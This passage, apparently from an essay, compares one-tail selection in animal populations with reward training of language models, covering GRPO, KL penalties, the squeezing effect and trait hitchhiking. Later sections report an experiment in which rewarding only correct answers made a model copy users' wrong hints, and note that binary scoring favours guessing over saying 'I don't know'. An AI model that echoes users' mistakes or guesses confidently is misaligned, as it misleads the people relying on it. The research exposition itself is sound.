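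The weight κ is large when selection is strong compared with drift, as it usually is in large populations. For example, suppose 100 sites in the genome each add one unit to the trait if they carry the plus variant, and mutation destroys plus variants ten times as readily as it creates them. Mutation alone would take the mean to about 9. If the best value is 50, the mean settles at about 46 when κ is 9, and at about 30 when κ is 1.

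In both cases selection favours higher values in every generation and the mean never reaches 50. A biologist studying such a population would see permanent directional selection, although the trait's best value is in the middle of its range. Lynch and Menor also consider a best value at the end of the possible range. Selection then always acts in the same direction and weakens as the mean gets closer to that value, much as it does for the herd with a fixed cut-off. Their results are theoretical and assume, for simplicity, that offspring inherit all the sites as one block. But they show that the mean can stop changing without being at the best value, and that two populations under identical selection can settle at different means because one is smaller.

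If selection stops, nothing opposes the push from mutation, which can then remove an organ that selection once maintained. The Mexican cave tetra is a well-known example. River populations of the species have ordinary eyes, while cave populations are blind. Cave embryos begin to form eyes, which then degenerate. When fish from different caves are crossed, some of the young can see, because different genes failed in different caves and each parent supplies working copies of genes that failed in the other.

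Mutation alone would be slow. If it disables one in 100,000 copies of a gene each generation, and nothing removes the broken copies, it takes about 69,000 generations to break half of all copies. An eye needs many genes, so sight could fail sooner. The cave fish don't show how much of the loss is due to biased mutation, the cause missing from Weismann's account. Selection may also have favoured fish with smaller eyes, because eyes use a lot of energy and food is scarce in caves.

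### A cliff on one side

The mean can also stop moving because high values reduce fitness slightly and low values reduce it greatly. In a *cliff-edge* model, fitness drops steeply on one side of the best value and declines gently on the other. Wolves that catch every horse slower than 53 km/h create the cliff. For the gentle slope, suppose a lightly built, fast mare has less fat to turn into milk, so that each km/h above 53 reduces her number of foals by 2% of what a horse at 53 km/h would have.

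The best speed for an individual is then 53 km/h, at the edge. But a herd that averaged 53 would lose half its members, because horses vary in speed. If speed follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5.3 km/h, the mean settles at about 61.8, almost 9 km/h above the edge. At that mean, slowing the herd by one kilometre per hour would slightly raise the fertility of each of the 95% of horses that escape, but losing another 1.9% of the herd to the wolves would cancel that gain.

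A herd that starts at an average of 60 km/h would therefore get about 1.8 km/h faster and then stop changing. The wolves would go on killing one horse in twenty, and in every generation the survivors would average about 0.6 km/h more than all the horses born. The lower fertility of the faster mares would then exactly cancel that gain. To somebody who recorded only the deaths, this would look like one-tail selection that had no effect for no apparent reason, just as Wallace described in Circassia.

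The more the horses vary, the further from the edge the mean settles. With half the spread it would settle at about 58.4 km/h, and with twice the spread at about 66 km/h. Heritability affects only how quickly the mean gets there. In a sense the model is a special case of ordinary opposing selection, but the disadvantage of a high value can be too small to notice in any individual because it needs to balance only the few deaths at the edge.

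The first snowfall may be such a cliff for the voles. A juvenile that finishes growing two weeks early ends up slightly smaller, but one that finishes two weeks late may die. If Bonnet and colleagues are right about the winter, we should expect voles to finish growing some time before the snow arrives.

Harris describes a related effect, the survival of the flattest, that concerns mutation instead of ordinary variation. Parents on a tall, narrow fitness peak have many offspring, but most mutate off the peak and do badly. Parents on a lower, broader peak have fewer offspring, but nearly all of them do fairly well, and in the long run their descendants can take over. Harris notes that experiments with evolving viruses have confirmed this. In both models the population ends up away from the value that is best for an individual, because offspring don't all have the same value as their parents.

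### Harder selection and luck

Breeders can speed up a slow response to selection by selecting harder, but only up to a point. Mallein, Paparella and colleagues (2025) showed in *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* that selecting harder beyond that point slows the response.

In Mallein and colleagues' model, every parent has the same number of offspring, and each offspring inherits its parent's genetic value, changed a little by mutation. An offspring's score is its genetic value plus random noise that isn't inherited, and only the highest scorers become parents. They ran the model with a population of 100,000 and varied both the noise and the number of parents. Reducing the number of parents made the population improve faster at first, but reducing it further made improvement slower.

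This happens because outstanding individuals are rare and ordinary ones are common. When there are only a few places, most can go to ordinary individuals with extraordinary luck, and many of the genetically best are not selected. Under milder selection, some of the best are selected in every generation even if their luck is only average. Very strong selection also reduces genetic variety, because the whole population then descends from a few recent ancestors. Mallein and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

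They give a formula for the turning point, the number of parents below which harder selection starts to backfire. It holds for very large populations and one particular shape of noise. A noisier score raises the turning point because luck has more influence on which offspring are selected. For 100,000 offspring, the formula puts the turning point at about 1,000 parents if the noise is four times as wide as the changes made by mutation, and at about 46 if the noise is only twice as wide.

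Removing the lowest tenth leaves 90,000 parents, which is much milder selection than either figure. One-tail culling is slow, but it avoids this problem unless the score is almost pure noise, and it loses little variety. The result matters for the choice between culling and picking the best. Picking the top tenth of a bell curve shifts the mean nine times as far in one generation as culling the lowest tenth, but that advantage may not last if the breeder goes on to pick the top hundredth or thousandth.

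### Tests for a sustained shift

Someone who sees low values disappear in every generation could use the following tests to find out whether the mean will keep rising. For most wild populations, running all of them would take decades.

1. Count the offspring of every individual, over its whole life and over the whole range of the trait. Parents must average more than their generation did at birth when each counts once for every offspring. Deaths at the low end don't establish this, because a cost later in life or higher up the range can cancel them.

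2. Rear the offspring of selected and unselected parents in the same conditions. The offspring of the selected parents must have the higher mean. In the wild, the nearest substitute is a positive covariance between fitness and breeding values. It isn't enough to show that the trait is heritable, since laying date is heritable too.

3. Stop selecting in part of the population and follow its birth-mean for several generations. If it falls by b each time, h²S in the rest of the population must be larger than b. This test also reveals a change in the environment, such as better pasture, that would have moved the mean without any selection.

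4. Find out whether the cut-off rises with the mean. If it doesn't, the most that we can predict is a limited shift that gets slower and slower.

5. After some generations, select part of the population in the opposite direction. If its mean doesn't move, little useful variation is left, and continued selection in the original direction will probably do little until mutation or crossing supplies more. If it does move, variation remains, but a cost at high values may still stop the rise, so the first test has to be repeated at the new mean.

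6. Repeat the whole procedure in several separate populations, to rule out drift. The number of generations has to be large enough for the predicted shift to stand out from the errors of measurement, which for the salmon would have meant far more than three.

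## How training by reward selects among a model's outputs

Selection is easier to study in a language model than in a wild population, where it can take decades to find out whether selection will keep moving a mean. A researcher can save the model before and after an update, compute the probability that each version assigns to the same output, and use these probabilities to work out exactly how a trait's average changed.

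### A trait's average after one update

Suppose a model has three possible replies to a prompt, of 10, 20 and 40 words, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The average length is 19 words. If an update changes the probabilities to 40%, 30% and 30%, the average rises to 22.

Soubki and colleagues analyse such changes using the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, which they write as ω. For the three replies, ω is 0.8, 1 and 1.5. Multiplying an old probability by ω gives the new one, so if s is an output's trait score and E is an average over the old model's outputs, the new average of the trait is E(ωs). The average of ω itself is 1, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The change in the trait's average is therefore

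Δs̄ = E(ωs) − E(s) = Cov(ω, s)

This is the selection term of the Price equation, with ω as fitness. For the three replies, it is 22 − 19 = 3 words.

The transmission term is zero because a 40-word reply has 40 words whichever version of the model produces it. Unlike the foals of fast horses, which fall back towards the mean, outputs keep their scores, so the response equals the whole selection differential, as if heritability were one. The transmission term matters when the score depends on something besides the prompt and the output. Soubki and colleagues give the example of a trait measured inside the model, such as how far its internal activity points in the direction that represents some concept. An update can rotate that direction, which changes the score of the same output.

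The formula also works for an average over many prompts, as long as the mix of prompts stays the same. The probabilities of all replies to any one prompt add up to 1 before and after the update, so ω averages 1 within each prompt. An update can therefore only move probability between replies to the same prompt, whereas in evolution a fast herd can outbreed a slow one. If a model writes long replies to hard questions and short replies to easy ones, the difference in length between the two groups adds nothing to the covariance, even if the easy questions earn far more reward.

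We can calculate ω only once we have the updated model, so Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes, not forecast them. A forecast also requires knowing how the training procedure sets ω, and procedures differ considerably in how they do this.

### Keeping the best answers or dropping the worst

In filtered fine-tuning, a training program samples several answers to each question, discards some and trains the model to imitate the rest. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model, describes a version that keeps only correct answers.

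Suppose the program samples six answers and ranks them by a normally distributed trait. On average, three of the answers lie 1.27, 0.64 and 0.20 standard deviations (σ) above the mean, and the other three lie the same distances below it. If the program keeps the best two, they average 0.95σ above the mean. If it drops only the worst, the other five average 1.27/5, or about 0.25σ, above the mean. If the model learns to reproduce the kept answers in the same proportions, its own mean shifts by the same amount, so keeping the best two moves it nearly four times as far as dropping the worst.

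Both shifts are a little smaller than in a large population, where keeping the top third gives 1.09σ and dropping the lowest sixth gives 0.30σ. Some groups of six happen to contain only good answers, and the program still discards the worst of them.

If nothing restores the lost variation between rounds, dropping the lowest sixth ten times leaves the top 16% of the original outputs, which average about 1.5σ above the original mean. If the spread recovered fully after each round, ten rounds would shift the mean by 3σ. A filter for correct answers uses a fixed cut-off, so it has no further effect on a question once all the model's answers to it are correct.

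Which model supplies the answers also matters. *DeepSeekMath* compares always sampling answers from the starting model with sampling them from the current model. The two methods performed about equally well early in training, but sampling from the current model was clearly better later on. Always sampling from the starting model is like selecting from the founding herd in every round of breeding, so later rounds can't build on earlier gains.

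### Scoring answers against their group

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which makes bad answers less likely as well as making good answers more likely. The program samples a group of answers to one question (64 in the paper's main run) and gives each a reward r. It then calculates each answer's *advantage*:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

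The size of the advantage determines how hard the program pushes an answer's probability up or, if the advantage is negative, down.

For pass-or-fail rewards, the advantage depends only on the share p of answers that pass. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that each passing answer gets √((1 − p)/p) and each failing answer gets −√(p/(1 − p)). In a group of eight, this gives the following values:

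| Answers that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none fail |

GRPO resembles breeding from the best when most answers fail, because it strongly reinforces the rare successes, and it resembles culling when most answers pass. In both cases, an answer that barely passes gets the same advantage as an excellent one. If answers pass when some quality exceeds a threshold, the reward therefore produces one-tail selection on that quality.

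When all eight answers in a group pass, every reward equals the group's mean, so the rewards don't push the model in any direction, as *DAPO* (2025) points out. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such groups "silent", along with groups in which every answer fails. If a model passes a question 90% of the time, about 43% of its groups of eight will be silent. At a 99% pass rate, 92% will be. Selection therefore weakens as failures become rare, just as selection for speed in horses weakens if wolves can catch only those below a fixed speed and few horses are that slow.

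*MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to judge image quality, reports that 3,282 of 20,832 groups (15.75%) had no variation in reward. *DAPO* proposes discarding such groups and sampling others until every group has some variation. Doing so slightly improved the image model's accuracy, but each pass through the training data took about 40% longer, so the researchers kept ordinary GRPO. Discarding these groups shifts training effort to questions that still produce both passes and failures, but it doesn't restart selection on questions the model always passes.

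A program can also compare each reward with a constant instead of the group's mean. The model then changes even when every answer in a group gets the same reward. But on a question that the model always passes, this change is the equivalent of genetic drift, because it favours whichever answers the program happened to sample and averages to zero across possible samples.

Graded rewards, by contrast, act as something close to a relative cut-off, because an answer that scores below its group's average loses probability however good it is. Suppose half the answers in a group score 0.90 and the other half 0.92. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1. Selection can continue for as long as the answers get different scores.

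### Penalising only wrong answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that it matters a good deal whether a program rewards passing answers or penalises failing ones, even if all passing answers have the same fitness. Either approach shifts probability from failing answers to passing ones, because probabilities must add up to 1.

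The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model built for math by the Chinese company Alibaba, on 7,500 problems from the MATH collection. The model produced eight answers to each problem, and a checker scored each answer +1 if right and −1 if wrong. One version of the training used only the wrong answers, and another used only the right ones. The researchers then tested the models on other problems, sampling 256 answers to each, and estimated how many problems each model would solve in one try and how many at least once in 256 tries.

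| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

Penalising wrong answers raised accuracy on MATH by 12.5 percentage points, although the training never rewarded right answers. As with the ten horses, the average can rise without any survivor improving. Lowering the probability of some wrong answers raises the total probability of the other answers, and much of that increase evidently went to right ones.

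Rewarding only right answers worked almost as well for a single try, but it lowered the model's score by nearly six points at 256 tries. Zhu and colleagues explain that rewarding the right answers the model sampled also takes probability from other answers, including right ones it didn't sample. Penalizing only wrong answers kept the model's answers almost as varied as before training.

The AIME figures are weaker evidence. AIME, a competition for American high-school students, has only 30 problems a year, so the gain from 46.7% to 53.3% is two problems. A second model, Qwen3-4B, gave a similar result on MATH, scoring 94.0% on a single try after negative-only training and 93.9% after GRPO. Both models belong to a family that is already good at mathematics, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that models with less prior knowledge might respond differently.

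Negative-only training stops changing the model once it makes no mistakes, because there is nothing left to penalise. However, Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably when they continued the training for hundreds of updates. They avoided this decline by also rewarding right answers, at a tenth of the strength, and this version scored 76.6% on MATH with one attempt per problem.

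### Where the removed probability goes

When wolves kill the slowest horse, each survivor's share of the herd grows by the same factor. Penalising one of a language model's outputs instead favours the alternatives that were already likely. The model assigns a number, called a *logit*, to each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). It converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total. Zhu and colleagues calculated how the logits change when training penalises a token with probability π. That token's logit falls in proportion to π(1 − π), and every other token's logit rises in proportion to π times its own probability, so likelier tokens get larger increases.

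The result can be surprising. Take a model with four possible one-word replies that differ in some trait, and let the program penalise only the reply with the lowest score. The table compares the gradient update with a plain cull that removes the same amount of probability. (The gradient column multiplies the changes in the logits by a step size of 5.)

| Trait score of reply | Before | After a plain cull | After the gradient update |
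|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (penalised) | 20% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 60% | 70.2% | 77.5% |
| 4 | 15% | 17.6% | 12.4% |
| 10 | 5% | 5.9% | 3.7% |
| Mean score | 1.70 | 1.99 | 1.64 |

The gradient update lowers the mean even though the program penalised only the worst reply. The most common reply gains so much probability that the two best replies lose some too, so the update isn't one-tail selection even though the reward has that form. The mean is guaranteed to rise only if fitness never falls as the trait rises, and here fitness (ω) falls from 1.29 for the reply that scores 1 to 0.75 for the reply that scores 10.

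*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the *squeezing effect* and shows that it is strongest when the penalised output was already unlikely. If the penalised reply in the example had started at 60% and the reply that scores 1 at 20%, all three unpenalised replies would have gained probability. The effect matters for one-tail selection because outputs in a thin tail are often unlikely. The 2025 analysis covers single tokens, but *SPS* (2026) argues that the effect also occurs with whole sequences.

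Squeezing may not fully explain why right answers sometimes lose probability. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses sometimes makes the preferred response less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) argues that the upward push on the preferred response should counteract squeezing, and attributes the loss to similarities in how the model represents the two responses internally. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found a related problem in GRPO, where penalties on wrong answers can leave right answers barely more likely, or less likely.

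Zhu and colleagues' model may have kept its answers so varied partly because their procedure penalises answers the model has just produced, which are usually not very unlikely. The procedure also pushes rare tokens only weakly, because the push is proportional to the token's probability. Squeezing might still contribute to the decline over hundreds of updates, as wrong answers become rarer, but their experiments don't test this.

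### A penalty for departing from the reference model

Developers often want to limit how much a model changes while it learns to earn reward. They can subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model departs from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before this training. The penalty is usually β times the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL), which is the average of log(new probability / reference probability) over the trained model's outputs. The number β sets the strength of this *KL penalty*.

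We can find the best policy under the penalty by considering small transfers of probability. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another must bring no gain. This requires r − β log(new probability / reference probability) to be the same for every output. Rearranging gives

new probability = reference probability × exp(r/β) / constant

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Mroueh derives the GRPO version of this formula, in which the advantage takes the place of r.

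Now suppose the reward is −1 for outputs below a cut-off and 0 for all others. Let q be the share of the reference model's outputs below the cut-off, and let w = exp(−1/β). The penalised outputs keep a fraction w of their weight and the others keep all of theirs, so the total weight is 1 − q + wq. For a normal trait with the cut-off at z, measured from the reference mean, the outputs above the cut-off contribute σφ(z) to the mean and those below contribute −σφ(z). Multiplying the lower contribution by w and dividing by the total weight gives the shift:

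shift in the mean = σφ(z)(1 − w) / (1 − q + wq)

If w is 0, this is the formula for complete removal. If w is 1, nothing changes. The table gives the results when 10% of the reference model's outputs are below the cut-off.

| Strength of penalty (β) | Weight that low outputs keep (w) | Shift in the mean | Share below the cut-off afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.017σ | 9.1% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.118σ | 3.9% |
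| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.166σ | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.195σ | 0.0005% |

These are final values, not shifts per round. As long as the reference model doesn't change, neither does the best policy, and further training can only bring the model closer to it. The shift can't exceed 0.195σ, the result of removing the lowest tenth once.

A weak KL penalty does almost nothing to preserve the low outputs. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04, which would make w about one in 70 billion for this reward. Many programs have no KL penalty, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025). Without one, every policy that avoids the low outputs earns the same reward, so the details of the updates, including squeezing and chance, determine which policy the model ends up with.

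GRPO doesn't use a constant reward of −1 or 0. The difference between the advantages of a pass and a fail is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which grows as failures get rarer, so the penalty becomes relatively weaker as the model improves. Mroueh shows that if each round reaches its optimum, the share of passes p in one round determines the share in the next:

next p = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) × exp(−1/(β√(p(1 − p)))))

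where p₀ is the reference model's share. Suppose the reference model passes 90% of the time and β is 5. The constant reward would raise this to 91.7%, but under GRPO it settles at about 96.3%. With β at 1, the constant reward gives 96.1%, whereas GRPO eliminates practically all failures within two rounds. Mroueh proves that the value where p settles is always above p₀, and it can be as high as 1.

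This theory assumes that the model can adopt any set of probabilities, and it leaves out the limit that GRPO places on the size of each update. Mroueh tested it on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The average success rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The success rate quickly reached 100% on some questions and went up and down on others. It hardly changed on questions where the starting model never succeeded, as we would expect when there is no variation to select on.

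### When the reference model moves

One version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* replaces the reference model with the current model at the start of each round, so each round's penalty measures only how far the model has moved since that round began.

With a reward of −1 or 0 and a fixed cut-off, n rounds of training multiply the weight of the low outputs by wⁿ, the same as a single round with β divided by n. When β is 1, the mean has shifted by 0.118σ after one round, 0.166σ after two and nearly 0.195σ after ten. The total shift approaches the limit for complete removal, because once no outputs are left below the cut-off, further rounds have nothing to remove.

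The mean can rise further if the cut-off moves too. If the program penalises the lowest tenth of the current model's outputs in each round, and the spread recovers between rounds, the mean rises by 0.118σ each time, or 1.18σ after ten rounds. A reward that increases along the whole range of the trait can also raise the mean further. If it rises by 1 for every standard deviation, then under the formula for the best policy a normal distribution moves up by σ/β each round without narrowing. A sustained shift therefore needs a reference that moves and a reward that still distinguishes between the outputs the model now produces.

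The two ways of handling the reference resemble Pearson's two hypotheses about the focus of regression. This is an analogy, not a result from the papers on KL penalties. A fixed reference acts like a fixed focus, because continued selection only maintains a limited shift. If a developer removes the reward but continues training with the penalty, the best policy is the reference model, so the model moves back towards it. A moving reference acts like a focus that moves with the mean, because each round starts from the previous round's gains and nothing pulls the model back once the reward is gone.

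The comparison doesn't extend to what happens after selection stops. With a fixed focus, a herd falls back toward that focus as soon as its members breed without selection, but a model's probabilities stay the same after training ends, whatever the reference was, because the KL penalty applies only during training.

### One set of weights produces every output

So far, ω has mostly depended on an output's own reward. But a language model calculates the probabilities of all its outputs from the same set of numbers, its *weights*. An update that raises or lowers the probability of one output changes those weights, so it also changes the probabilities of others, including replies to prompts that never came up in training. In contrast, when wolves kill the slowest horse in one herd, the speeds of the horses in neighbouring herds don't change.

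Developers rely on training to improve answers that the program never scored. Zhu and colleagues tested their models on problems outside the training set, and accuracy on MATH rose by 12.5 points even though the program had never rewarded or penalised an answer to any of those problems. The same mechanism can produce unwanted changes, as when a right answer loses probability because the model represents it much like a wrong one. The covariance equation still holds, because it covers every output whether or not the program sampled it. But we can no longer determine ω from the reward for outputs that the program didn't sample.

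Shared weights also allow a model to produce better outputs than any it produced before. Suppose an answer has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently. Only about one answer in 38,000 will be perfect, so the program will probably never sample one. If selection among imperfect answers raises accuracy at each step to 99%, about 37% of answers will be perfect. The maize breeders obtained plants unlike any in the founding population in much the same way.

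How far this happens in practice is uncertain. *DeepSeekMath* found that training made the model's majority answer right more often, but didn't raise its chance of producing at least one right answer in many tries. The paper concludes that the training seemed to make existing right answers more common instead of improving the model's basic abilities. That resembles Johannsen's beans, where selection only sorted existing types. But the result comes from one model with seven billion weights and doesn't rule out larger gains from longer training or larger models.

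### Is evolution a good model for training?

One argument for comparing training to evolution is that the Price equation describes both. Soubki and colleagues also cite earlier work that used the equation to describe learning algorithms. But the equation is an identity, so the fact that it holds for both isn't evidence that training works like evolution.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty is a stronger argument that training selects among outputs. For a given prompt and a fixed reference policy, the ratio of an output's new probability to its reference probability depends only on its reward. Two outputs with the same reward therefore keep their relative frequencies, as two equally fit types of horse would on average. In this ideal case, training does select among outputs, and the results for relative and fixed cut-offs apply directly. Actual updates only approximate this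 ideal, as the squeezing effect shows.

The main argument against the comparison is that mutations are random, while gradient updates are calculated to raise the expected reward. A mutation occurs whether or not it would help the animal, and selection then removes many of the harmful ones. A training program uses the sampled rewards to calculate how to change each weight. It is as if a horse that nearly got caught had foals whose genes had changed in ways that made them faster. Training can therefore improve a model much more quickly than random mutation and culling could, so arguments about how long a population must wait for a useful mutation don't apply to it.

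A defender of the analogy can reply that selection theory doesn't require mutations to be random. The breeder's equation predicts a response from existing variation, whatever its source. This reply is fair for traits of the outputs that the program samples. It is less convincing for outputs the program doesn't sample, because the shared weights determine how those change, and a herd has no equivalent of shared weights.

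Evolution is a much closer model of *population-based training*, in which developers train many networks at once. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) describes a version in which each network learns by gradients for a while. The program then replaces some networks with copies of others, so that networks with higher fitness reproduce more often. It also mutates the copies by making small random changes to their *hyperparameters*, which are settings such as the size of each update.

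Borghi and colleagues prove that the population's mean setting approaches the best one exponentially fast if there is a single best setting and selection is strong enough. Even in this case, gradient updates change the networks' weights between rounds of selection, and each copy inherits what the original network has learned.

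## Measured shifts in the traits of language models

Training can change traits that aren't part of the reward. Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking* and compare it to an experiment by the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone in 1959. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

Soubki and colleagues first reproduced the effect in a simulation small enough to calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible replies to each. Every reply had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning the reward, and some replies also had a trait that had no effect on the reward. The trait spread during training when it was more common among good replies and declined when it was more common among bad ones. If no reply had the trait, its frequency could not change.

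### Learning to copy a hint

They then trained a real model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic such as (36 + 22) × 6. The model had to reply with just one of four letters, so it could not write out its working. Each prompt included a suggestion from the user, for example that the answer might be B. The reward was 1 for the right letter and 0 for any other, whether or not the reply agreed with the user.

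The training had six versions. In the first five, the suggestions were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and the sixth had no suggestions. Each version ran three times, for 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight sampled answers per question. All six versions used the same underlying questions, so the accuracy of the suggestions was the only deliberate difference between the first five.

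To measure how much the models followed hints, Soubki and colleagues used 512 other questions and gave each one two different wrong hints. If the right answer was A, for example, the hints might be B and C. They counted how often the model chose B when the hint was B, and subtracted how often it chose B when the hint was C. This removes ordinary mistakes, because a model that miscalculates will choose B equally often in both cases. The result is 0 if hints make no difference and 1 if the model always copies them.

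Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. In models trained with hints that were right 25% or 10% of the time, or with no hints, the measured effect of a hint was close to zero at the end of training.

The covariance between reward and agreement with the hint explains where the line falls. Suppose that a model guesses at random among the four options. On a question with a right hint, an answer that matches the hint earns 1 and any other answer earns 0, so the covariance is ¼ × ¾ = 3/16. On a question with a wrong hint, a matching answer never earns anything, and the covariance is −¼ × ¼ = −1/16. If a share p of the hints are right, the average is

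p × 3/16 − (1 − p) × 1/16 = (4p − 1)/16

| Hints that are right | Covariance at the start, for a guessing model | Wrong hints followed after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.04 | Almost none |
| 25% | 0 | Almost none |
| 50% | +0.06 | Almost all |
| 75% | +0.13 | Almost all |
| 90% | +0.16 | Almost all |

The covariance is zero at 25% because a hint that is right one time in four gives no information about which of four options is correct. For a model that ignores the hints, gets a share c of the questions right and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other options, the same steps give a covariance of c(1 − c)(4p − 1)/3. This still changes sign at 25%, but it approaches zero as c approaches 1. Training would therefore not have pushed a model that could already do all the sums towards copying, since all eight of its answers to each question would have earned the same reward.

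When hints are right 10% of the time, a model that is guessing can raise its success rate from 25% to 30% by avoiding the suggested option. The models didn't clearly learn to do this. Their scores on the measure were near zero, while always avoiding the hint and guessing among the other options would have given −⅓. The advantage may have been too small to matter in 100 updates. Copying hints that are right half the time helps a guesser much more, raising its success rate from 25% to 50%.

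But covariance on the training questions doesn't fully explain the copying. When a hint is wrong, copying it always gives a wrong answer, so the reward for that question discourages copying. The models still copied hints in the tests, which used only wrong ones. They must have learned to do so from the questions with right hints, because the same weights produce all their answers.

Copying can also persist because it is common. If all eight answers to a question match the hint, they earn the same reward and have no effect on the model. Doing the arithmetic would make the model right every time instead of half the time, but a model that always copies never produces those better answers, so training cannot select them.

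Soubki and colleagues call this behaviour sycophancy, which may be too harsh a word. A model that can't do a sum without writing out the steps is right to trust a source that is correct half the time. In the tests, however, every hint was wrong, so that trust was no longer justified. The experiment still shows that rewarding only correct answers can produce a model that repeats users' mistakes. Because the questions matched across versions, it is also controlled evidence that the accuracy of the hints made the difference.

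### Predicted and measured changes

Soubki and colleagues also used sampled answers to estimate the change in hint-following from the covariance at every update, and added up the estimates over the run. Every five updates, they sampled new answers to measure hint-following directly. At the end of training, the average estimate was within 0.033 of the average measurement for every version, on a scale where always copying scores 1.

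The close agreement between the two figures is reassuring but expected, because the covariance equation, applied here after each update, is an identity. The figures could differ only through sampling error or a mistake in the calculation.

In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues applied the same accounting to a model's internal activity. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics problems and used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks down the activity at one layer into 32,768 features, of which at most 100 are active at any one token. They tracked 15 features, chosen by their correlation with correct answers before training: the five with the most positive correlation, the five with the most negative, and five with almost none.

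Training could change only the layers after the one being measured, so a given text always produced the same feature scores. Any change in a feature's average therefore had to come from selection among outputs. Over 20 updates and three runs, the predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. The line relating them had a slope of 1.02, where 1 would mean that they also matched in size.

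A feature's correlation with right answers, measured before training, generally predicted the direction of its change but not the size. Features associated with right answers generally became more active and those associated with wrong answers less active, while neutral features mostly stayed near their starting levels. The features levelled off after three to five updates, although the model continued to get more answers right.

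When Soubki and colleagues let training change every layer, the transmission term was no longer zero. In the first three updates, selection raised one feature's average by about 0.10 in each of the three runs. But the updates also changed how the model represented any given text, which lowered the average by about 0.15, so the feature became less active even though selection favoured it. Fresh samples confirmed both effects. The transmission term was on average more than half as large as the total change among the five features most associated with right answers, but only 2% as large among the five most associated with wrong answers.

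### Forecasting a run from its first round

A smaller experiment from 2026 used the quantities that animal breeders use to test whether measurements from the first round of selection can predict the last, which Soubki and colleagues did not test. It was a five-week course project on two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, and its results need repeating on a larger scale.

The researcher first fine-tuned the models either to favor risky gambles or to tend to write insecure computer code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on those. The researcher varied the judge and the source of the competing answers. After each round, the model received a score from 0 to 1 based on its answers to a separate set of prompts. For gambling, the score was the share of answers that chose the risky option. For insecure code, the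 model described its own coding habits, and its original version rated how insecure the described habits were.

Two quantities predict the selection differential. *Spread* is the standard deviation of the trait among the six answers, and *agreement* is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the trait. The forecast is

S ≈ spread × agreement

If the answers have a spread of 0.4 and the agreement is 0.5, the two kept answers should average about 0.2 higher than all six. If the judge's preferences are unrelated to the trait, the agreement is zero and so is the predicted change. The formula leaves out a factor for how severe the selection is, but this makes little difference here because that factor is 0.95 when the best two of six are kept.

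Over 367 rounds, the product of spread and agreement accounted for 80% of the variance in the actual selection differentials. Training then moved the model's score most of the way to the average score of the answers the judge had kept, roughly as expected if heritability were one. Predicting that the model's next score would equal that average gave a mean error of 0.081, compared with 0.128 for predicting no change.

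The longer forecast used only measurements from the first round and applied the rule repeatedly for the rest of the run. Its error in the final score averaged 0.118, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change. The no-change forecast was easy to beat because the runs moved nearly half the scale on average. The longer forecast's error grew only from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead, mostly because the models moved furthest in the first rounds and then levelled off.

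Two interventions, each tried only once, support the idea that spread and agreement cause the change rather than merely accompany it. In one run, the answers had become so alike that the score had stopped changing. Adding answers from the original model restored the spread, and the score began to change again. In another run, the score had risen almost to the top of the scale, and replacing the judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answer brought it back down.

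The forecasts failed mainly when agreement changed during a run. A judge's agreement with a trait depends on the answers it chooses from, which change as training proceeds. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seeds, some scores rose and others fell, which no forecast that holds agreement constant could have predicted.

### Why a zero for "I don't know" favours guessing

The judge in the course project always kept the best two answers. Developers' tests and rewards are often one-sided in a less obvious way, penalising a mistake in one direction without separately penalising the opposite mistake.

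Most tests of factual knowledge give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. This scoring penalizes only the low tail of a model's readiness to answer. A model at the low end says "I don't know" even when it could have answered correctly, and loses a point each time. A model at the high end loses nothing by answering when it has no idea, because a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know."

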